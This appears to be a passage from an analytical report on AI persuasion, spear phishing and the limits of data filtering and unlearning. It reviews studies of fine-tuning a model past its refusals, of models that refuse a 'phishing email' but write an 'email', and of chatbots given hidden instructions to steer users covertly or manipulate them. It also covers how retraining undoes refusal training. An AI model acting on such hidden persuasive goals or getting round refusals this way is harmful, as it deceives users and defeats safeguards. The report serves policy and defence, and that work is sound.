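In a smaller study of training, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still refused when told to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and then on examples of persuasive argument.

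That last step raised the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's rating scale, while a neutral text produced a change of 0.056. Training the model further on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text.

These results on training methods are the opposite of Hackenburg and colleagues', since imitation worked this time and learning from a measure of success didn't. The different starting models may explain much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy blog, so it had more to learn from examples of decent argument. Dalmiere and colleagues also reused the data from the previous training stage in the final one, didn't register their plan in advance, and tested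 written texts rather than conversations. Their study is therefore poor evidence about which training method is best, but it adds to the evidence that someone with a small open model can make it noticeably more persuasive.

### Who controls size, training and prompts

Limiting what models can do by capping their size looks like a poor way to reduce political persuasion. Even if a government could hold everyone to a tenth of today's compute, the main estimate implies that a typical conversation would still move people about eight points instead of nine and a half, and a better prompt could more than make up the difference. Existing models would also stay in circulation.

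Post-training is a better target for limiting what models can do. Whatever changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added more persuasive power than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. A developer could test each new version for persuasion before release, as companies already do for help with biological weapons, and reject any version that was much more persuasive than the last. The March version's drop in accuracy would have been a good reason to re-examine it anyway. But models seem to persuade partly by giving a lot of relevant information, which also makes them useful to students and patients. None of the experiments discussed here tried to make a model less persuasive while keeping it useful.

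A developer that limits its own models also can't limit the ones other people train. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with little computing power could use their method to turn a small open model into a strong persuader. The warning is fair, but the experiment also needed a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations. At nine minutes each, those conversations took more than 8,000 hours, and participants' opinions had to be measured before and after. OpenAI could have noticed the training because it ran on the company's own service. An attacker could presumably use an open model as the reward model instead, though the researchers didn't test that.

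The conversations would be harder for a newcomer to get. An established scam business collects them every day and knows who paid, which is a better measure of success than a survey.

The results on prompts give some support to controlling use, but only where an honest company supervises the service. A bank that puts an assistant on its website writes the system prompt, so it can leave out any instruction to push customers towards a product, and an auditor can check the prompt. The provider can also look for prompts that ask for covert persuasion. These safeguards don't stop an attacker who runs a model on his own computer and writes his own prompt. Even on a provider's servers, he can disguise the prompt, as the dating-app studio did.

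### Personal data in political arguments

Many people worry less about a model's general eloquence than about its access to personal data. A chatbot with a file on each voter might find the particular argument that would persuade that voter. If so, privacy rules and limits on what deployers feed into the model would be a strong defence.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of personal data in three ways. In one, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the other two, they trained either the main model or the reward model with that information plus nine further facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Personal data added 0.43 points on average across all the tests, with a range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. The effect is probably real, but it is small compared with every other effect in the table except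 the reward model's gain on commercial models.

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans briefly debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without it.

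An increase in odds sounds larger than the same change in probability. If someone has a 40% chance of ending up at or above some level of agreement after debating a person, raising the odds by 81.2% makes it about 55%. That would still be a substantial effect. But the comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the data. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which could easily be chance. To isolate the data, one has to compare GPT-4 with itself:

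$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

So the data raised the odds by roughly 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 they found a mistake in the calculation. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give a range from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, and say they can't conclusively establish any advantage from personalisation on this comparison alone.

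Even after the correction, the best estimate is that personal data accounts for more of GPT-4's lead over humans than the switch from human to machine does. But each of the two GPT-4 groups had only 150 people, so the estimate is very imprecise and is consistent with an effect as small as the one in the British experiments.

The debates also differed from the British conversations in ways that could make personal data more useful. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data helped it choose which issues to raise. That choice matters more when there is room for only one or two issues than when a model can make 25 claims. In a longer conversation, people also tell the model what they care about, so data collected beforehand adds less. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by varying the length of the debate.

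Other experiments have had mixed results on personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when it matched them to the reader's psychological profile. In the wider literature, some studies find that personalisation adds about three points and others find little or no effect. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 had personal data and did no better than a neutral text, but the study can't show whether the data made a difference because no group read arguments GPT-4 had written without it.

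Keeping demographic data away from a chatbot may be worthwhile for privacy, but it probably won't make the chatbot much less convincing on political issues. The experiments provide less evidence about richer data. None of them gave a model years of someone's private messages, for example.

### Personal data in phishing emails

A fraudster who emails a bookkeeper needs a reason for writing that fits her circumstances, but he doesn't need to change her mind. Because she hasn't told him anything yet, he has to get facts about her from somewhere else.

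Early AI-written phishing emails were only moderately good at getting people to click. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared click rates for several kinds of email sent to people. It found that 19–28% of recipients clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 30–44% on emails written by GPT, and 69–79% on emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules.

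*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a trial on 101 volunteers, in which automated phishing software had caught up with human experts. The software's emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as the experts' emails, while ordinary phishing got 12%. Having a person check the software's work raised the figure only to 56%.

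The two kinds of successful email used very different amounts of data. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the software built a profile of each person's projects, interests and colleagues, so its email might mention the recipient's latest paper. The experts knew only that their targets studied or worked at universities. They wrote one friendly invitation to join a research project and sent it to the whole group.

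Detailed profiles made no visible difference to the click rate, but each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a difference of more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also didn't have the AI write emails without the profiles, so they can't say what the profiles contributed. When they asked people why they had trusted the email, about 40% of those who answered in the AI groups mentioned the personal details, compared with about 20% in the expert group. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants who rated 35 AI-written emails also found the more personal ones less suspicious. Both findings rely on what people said about the emails, which is weaker evidence than how they acted on them.

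The saving in labour is much clearer. Doing the same job by hand took the researchers 34 minutes per target, including 23 spent looking the person up. The software did everything for about four cents. The models never refused to do the research. Most refused to write a "phishing email", but they usually agreed once the researchers asked for an "email".

A much larger trial gives a better estimate of what personal data adds. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its regular security training. They started with only the staff's email addresses. A program searched for each address, read the first five results, and had small open models write a profile and then an email. The program found information about 52% of the staff.

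| Email | Arrived | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 (about 10%) |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

In Czybik and colleagues' study, people sent personalised emails were about one and a half to two times as likely to click as similar people sent generic ones. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most people who received a generic email were staff about whom the search had found nothing. Those staff may differ from their colleagues in other ways. More of their addresses may be out of use, for instance. The lower estimate uses about 600 people who did have public information but were sent generic emails. On average, about 7% of those sent the AI's generic email clicked, as did about 5% of those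 sent the human one. This comparison rests on only about 35 clicks, so the true figure is uncertain.

Even that may overstate the effect of personal data, because the emails also differed in subject. The generic ones were a password reset and a survey about communication at the university. The personalised ones were mostly messages such as conference invitations and offers to collaborate, and the earlier trial had shown that a general invitation of that kind can be very effective. A fairer test would send everyone an invitation and vary only the personal details.

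More personal data didn't make the emails more effective either. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI-written personalised emails into three groups by the length of their profiles. About 12% clicked in the groups with short and medium profiles, but only about 6% did in the group with long ones, barely above the rate for generic emails. The models tended to use facts directly when they had only a few, but paraphrased them and wrote vaguer messages when they had many. So taking down most of her posts might not protect the bookkeeper much if the photographs from the trade fair stayed up.

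The researchers recommend publishing less personal information that anyone can link to an email address, but accept that universities and public bodies often have to name their staff. Their results suggest that removing all of this information would work better than removing some of it, though few organisations could remove it all.

In the trial, personalised emails written by a human expert got more than twice as many clicks as those written by the models. The expert, a senior researcher with experience in phishing, used the same kind of public information and had at most seven minutes per target. One expert and 99 emails are a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. The writer's skill made a big difference when the available facts were similar.

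So the model's ability matters more in phishing than its size seems to matter in political argument. The German trial used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In a brief side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than they did, and in the American trial Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched the experts. A fraudster limited to small models would probably catch fewer people, but anyone can download open-weight models many times larger. The small models' results also relied partly on GPT-4o, because the researchers trained their email writer on examples it had invented. At about three cents an email, a fraudster with a 10% click rate can make up for a lack of skill by writing to more people.

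## How much the setting changes what a persuasive model achieves

In the political experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In ordinary life, a persuader has to bring the subject up. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, which was easy to notice. A subtler chatbot might escape notice, but it would also have fewer chances to persuade.

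Three experiments from 2026 show how much the setting matters. In all of them, the persuader is whoever writes the model's instructions, so the experiments mainly concern misuse by a provider or deployer.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else used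 the ordinary version, but the researchers assigned 632 of them to also have one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. About four in five of the 632 took that survey.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that compares a shift with how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. (The first figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

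The two models behind the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, can persuade people. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then gave all users a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which nearly doubled that share, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Most political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about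 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

But missed encounters explain only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the overall effect, and the open conversation would still have been about five times as powerful.

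The length of the argument probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The chatbot wrote about 54 words on basic income in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen a mention weeks earlier. In a related test about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 after three weeks. More mentions didn't seem to help. The third of the group whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but didn't change their minds any more than the bottom third did.

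The models in earlier experiments were persuasive because they had several minutes on one subject. A chatbot that has to persuade people without their noticing rarely gets that long. For example, someone who asks for help with a household budget reads two sentences about basic income and goes back to the budget.

A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more aggressively, but users would be more likely to notice. Users found even this restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. That may deter a company that depends on its customers' goodwill, but it would matter less to a government that controls a popular chatbot and cares more about an election than about revenue.

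Velez and colleagues note that their study could overstate or understate how persuasive a chatbot would be in other settings. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to hold ten conversations a week, both of which should have increased the chatbot's effect. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train its model to persuade, and participants knew that they might see persuasive material. Even a very small average effect could decide a close election if the chatbot had enough users.

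### When the persuader starts the conversation

Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that the main obstacle is getting people's attention, which is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence that the laboratory results carry over to the real world. This is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, although a successful covert campaign would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

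A political campaign can start conversations with voters itself. American campaigns have begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Many people will ignore such messages. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but much smaller than the low price of running a chatbot would suggest.

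Current models are very persuasive once someone is willing to talk. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

### Shoppers who came to choose a book

People who ask a chatbot what to buy have already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

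| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

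Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the sponsored share. That share more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade shoppers, with the same interface and models. They tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and found no significant differences between them. Each model served only about 80 shoppers per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point gap between two of them. Still, banning only the most capable model from shops would have done little to reduce the sponsored share in this experiment.

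The chatbots rarely made false claims. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but shoppers' choice of a sponsored book was most closely associated with how the chatbots described the other books, which they did with caveats or in a flat sentence. A filter for false claims would have caught very little of this. Shoppers may be able to protect themselves by asking for a different format. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user largely undid a similar bias towards sponsored products in twelve models. A table gives each product the same space, which makes it harder to neglect the alternatives.

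Secrecy weakened persuasion here too, but much less than in the political experiment. With the subtle chatbot, twice as many people still chose sponsored books as would have by chance, and very few of them noticed. This worked because every shopper had come to choose a book, so each recommendation was an opportunity to promote a sponsored one. Most shoppers also had no settled opinion of the books they were comparing, whereas the political chatbot usually argued against a view that people already held.

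The stakes were low, however. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most people in every group gave up a book for much less than its price. They may not have cared much which book they chose. It is hard to tell from this how easily a chatbot could steer a more important choice, such as which pension to take.

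### Investments, public policy and health

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues covers more kinds of decision. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side. Others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive anyone.

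The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a change were twice as high with the model as with the cards. The table shows the results for people who began on the opposite side. The percentages come from the study's counts.

| Decision | Switched after cards | Switched after model with goal only | Switched after model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
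|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

The difference between topics was even greater among people who started out neutral or already agreed with the model. The odds ratio for a much stronger preference under the manipulative instructions was 4.76 for investments, 1.46 for policy and 1.04 for health.

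Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But when instructed to manipulate, it got a larger share of people to switch supplements than to switch sides on a policy. Its odds ratio in health was lower because the ratio compares the model with cards, and the health cards worked so well. The researchers presented those cards as reviews from other users, while the investment cards contained analysts' opinions. The cards therefore explain part of the difference between the domains. The model did also seem less convincing on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

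Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, so changes in belief can be a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured behaviour directly and found sizeable effects on political actions, but the effects on behaviour in the DeepMind study were mostly modest. When the DeepMind study's model had manipulative instructions, 62% of people in the investment experiment staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those shown the cards. The model had no clear effect on political donations.

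More manipulation didn't reliably make the model more successful. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, but the effect on people's views and actions was about the same. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

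The count of techniques is also uncertain, because it was made by another model that agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. If the finding holds, a deployer can't judge how persuasive its chatbot is by counting manipulative phrases. Blocking those phrases would still be more respectful of users, but it might not make the chatbot any less persuasive.

### Labels, warnings and instructions

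In the bookshop, the share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the "Sponsored" label and warning, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a fall of about 12 points, and the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point fall would have left most of the chatbot's influence.

Labels that identify a chatbot as AI do even less in political conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of the people who saw no label still knew they were talking with an AI, so the label added little new information. Showing a third group the chatbot's instructions,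 including the order to hide its goal, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

Warning people about AI persuasion can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, with no significant loss of trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

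It isn't clear why the shoppers' warning had so much less effect, since it also disclosed that the chatbot would promote certain products. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the labels but didn't realise that the chatbot's arguments were slanted too. The political warnings described that slant directly. Voters who become suspicious can also keep the opinion they already had, but shoppers still have to choose a book.

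Disclosure is therefore a weak control when it only identifies the speaker or the sponsor, and a moderately good one in politics when it explains the speaker's aim. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required the weaker kind, making providers responsible for ensuring that people know they are talking with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a duty to disclose persuasive intent, but they acknowledge that it depends on what the deployer reports. A dishonest deployer would omit the disclosure or lie in it. The general warning avoids this problem because a provider or a school can give it without knowing what any particular chatbot is being used for.

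The chatbot's instructions are a better target than the label. In the bookshop, they determined whether the chatbot steered many customers or hardly influenced anyone's choice. They can also make a chatbot safer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that telling models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. For shops, Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals and having independent auditors check system prompts. Auditors who can't see the prompts could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, as Velez and colleagues propose. This should work well for a public chatbot that gives everyone similar advice, but less well for one that treats each customer differently.

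### What doesn't carry over to fraud

None of these experiments tested a scam, and the small effect of covert political persuasion is no reason to expect AI fraud to fail. The political chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up politics, but a fraudster writes first and chooses the subject, as in the bookkeeper's email, which is about a payment from its first line.

A fraudster also doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose a scam takes $5,000 from one target in a thousand. It brings in an average of $5 per target, while an AI-written email costs a few cents. An experiment with 400 people in each group would probably find no victims.

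The bookshop's 61% isn't a success rate for scams either. The books were real and free, and customers had no reason to distrust the shop. A scam victim has to send her own money to a stranger, often when a bank or a relative could object. But a fraudster can spend weeks on one person and target those who seem most vulnerable, which none of the three experiments allowed.

The results on AI labels don't transfer either. Labels made no difference in the British experiment because people already knew they were talking with a machine. Customers of the dating apps that Anthropic investigated thought they were talking with a person, so an AI label might have ended many of those conversations.

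The investment experiment comes closest to fraud, since a model with a hidden goal changed how people divided a sum of money. But the sum was hypothetical, the real stake was about a dollar, and participants believed they were testing a genuine investment platform. The result suggests that people readily take financial advice from a chatbot when they trust the company behind it. Criminals who run fake investment sites already try hard to look like a trustworthy company, and they would write the chatbot's instructions themselves.

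## Whether an ability can be removed from a model and kept from spreading

Most controls on use don't affect a criminal who runs a model on his own computer and writes its instructions. What he can do then depends on the model's abilities and whether he could get a better one elsewhere.

### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

The first chance to limit an ability comes before training. The developer uses a classifier to flag passages on the dangerous topic in the training text, deletes them, trains the model on the rest, and tests whether it can answer questions on the topic. If it can, the developer has to work out what the classifier missed and train the model again, which is very expensive for a large one.

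Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer gathers a *forget set* of examples of the unwanted knowledge and a *retain set* of material that the model should still handle well. The developer then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget set, while trying to keep its performance on the retain set steady.

Refusal training also starts with a finished model, but it doesn't try to remove knowledge. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. Models sometimes overgeneralise from these examples and refuse harmless requests too.

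Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing an ability and removing it. A developer has removed an ability only if nobody can get the model to show it, even with trick prompts or further training. Refusal training only suppresses an ability. Filtering and unlearning aim to remove it, but unlearning often leaves traces that let the knowledge return, sometimes by accident. Removal is also hard to verify, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

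Filtering is weak in a different way because the developer has to find nearly all the relevant text. The model learns from every document the classifier misses, and researchers can't yet say reliably which documents give a model which ability. A model may also work out a dangerous fact by combining harmless ones that no sensible filter would remove. Unlearning can sometimes work from a sample of the relevant text, because the training may generalise from the forget set to the rest of the topic.

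### What remains when anyone can download the model

When a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and account checks on the provider's servers. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but further training can undo them. If the model never acquired some piece of knowledge, every copy lacks it too, and to add it someone has to find the right text and train the model on it.

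This is the strongest technical argument for limiting what models can do. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude from it that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to keep the training data free of biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge of it with a fairly harmless stand-in, a public set of questions on topics such as the genetics of viruses.

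Their filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of suspicious terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on these topics. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small language model then classified each remaining document as being about the dangerous topic or about ordinary biology. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the first stage flagged.

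The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. Ordinary multiple choice is a poor test here, since always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

They then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. The researchers also retrained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model for legitimate use. This quickly disabled the circuit breakers they had tested for comparison, but did not give the filtered models any of the missing biology knowledge.

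A lack of computing power wouldn't stop a determined group from going further, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. EleutherAI thinks the difficulty of finding good text might stop them. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the questions and documents used in the study, and real weapons knowledge would presumably be harder to collect.

The models in the study were weak, even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard questions. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

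A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breakers helped, but every defence failed against an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

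This limit matters less when the user has to find the information himself, because he could simply read it, than when the model can search the web for him and explain what it finds. The same limit is useful to a provider that keeps its model private, because the provider could offer everyone the filtered model and give only trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material.

### Newer results on filtering

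Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards its harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

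The filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of its answers stated that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Filtering slightly reduced its knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The effect on medical knowledge grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that people worry about are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

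They also found that even a small increase in the classifier's labelling error rate made the filter much less effective, which supports the claim that filtering has to find nearly all of the material it targets. A developer can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but then the model gets worse at other subjects as well.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. They regularly interrupted training on the filtered text to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

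| Method, for a model with 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same, followed by unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The extra step made catching up about 20 times harder than filtering alone did. It reduced the model's ability in biology slightly more than filtering did, but far less than it reduced the model's ability in medicine.

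The absolute numbers are less reassuring. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even two million is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. EleutherAI's models resisted 300 million tokens, but they were tested on particular facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted the next word of medical articles. That depends partly on knowing how such articles sound, which a model can pick up quickly, so their result may overstate how fast the knowledge itself returned.

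A filter has to be very thorough because the small share it misses can still be a lot of text. Suppose that 0.1% of a 550-billion-token collection, or 550 million tokens, concerns a dangerous subject. A filter that catches 99% of that text leaves 5.5 million tokens, 55 times as many as the filtered medical model needed to catch up. The comparison is rough, because a model probably learns less from text scattered through a huge collection than from the same text concentrated in one place. EleutherAI's filter must also have missed some documents, and it still worked.

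The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026). They found that the filtered model's advantage in resisting retraining could disappear or even reverse. Their runs were short and repeated only three times each, so it is too early to dismiss the original result. Their finding also concerns how quickly someone can teach the model the missing biology. The model still lacks that knowledge when people download it, and an attacker still needs text containing it to retrain the model.

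Siddiqui and colleagues answer the broader objection that removal is futile by pointing out that most attackers have limited resources. A measure that adds weeks of skilled work would stop many of them. That is a good argument for filtering out weapons biology, where stopping even a few capable attackers would matter a lot. It is a weaker argument for fraud, because one person who restores an ability can publish the altered model for everyone else.

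### Why phishing is harder to filter out than virology

Dangerous biology suits training-data filtering because the text is fairly distinct. Few documents explain how to make a virus more infectious, those documents use specialised terms, and most people never need a model trained on them.

EleutherAI compared its results with those of two other teams, which had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Those teams' models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. This is a hypothesis, since the teams used different models and methods, but it fits their results.

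The email to the bookkeeper contains no precise knowledge of this kind. To write it, a model has to know how suppliers address their customers, how to mention a trade fair naturally, and how to ask for a payment without sounding rude. It could learn all this from business letters, charity appeals, novels and advice columns. If a developer deleted enough text to prevent the email, the model also couldn't write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice.

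A narrower filter that removed only text about scams is feasible but would probably do more harm than good. Many people ask chatbots whether a message is a scam, and a model that had never read about scams would give them worse advice. A fraudster would lose little, because he could describe the email he wanted or paste in an example. EleutherAI's experiment suggests that a model can make good use of material supplied in the prompt.

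Some parts of fraud are easier to separate. Instructions for laundering stolen money are more like weapons biology than letter-writing, so filtering might keep them out of a model, although professional criminals already have them. Copying a particular person's voice is a separate function, which the maker of a speech program can leave out.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Beam model's developer filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data but left filters tailored to individual harms to future training. Removing personal data helps protect privacy, but it wouldn't prevent spear phishing, because a fraudster can look up the target and give the model the facts.

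### Attempts to separate good uses from bad ones

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove a model's ability to write persuasive or phishing text. Two 2026 experiments on related problems give some idea of what would happen.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) addresses knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how to find software flaws. Defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary, and a model represents their requests in similar ways internally, so ordinary unlearning damages its handling of both. Ronchetti's method records the model's internal activity during harmless requests, then changes only parts of the model's processing that those requests hardly use.

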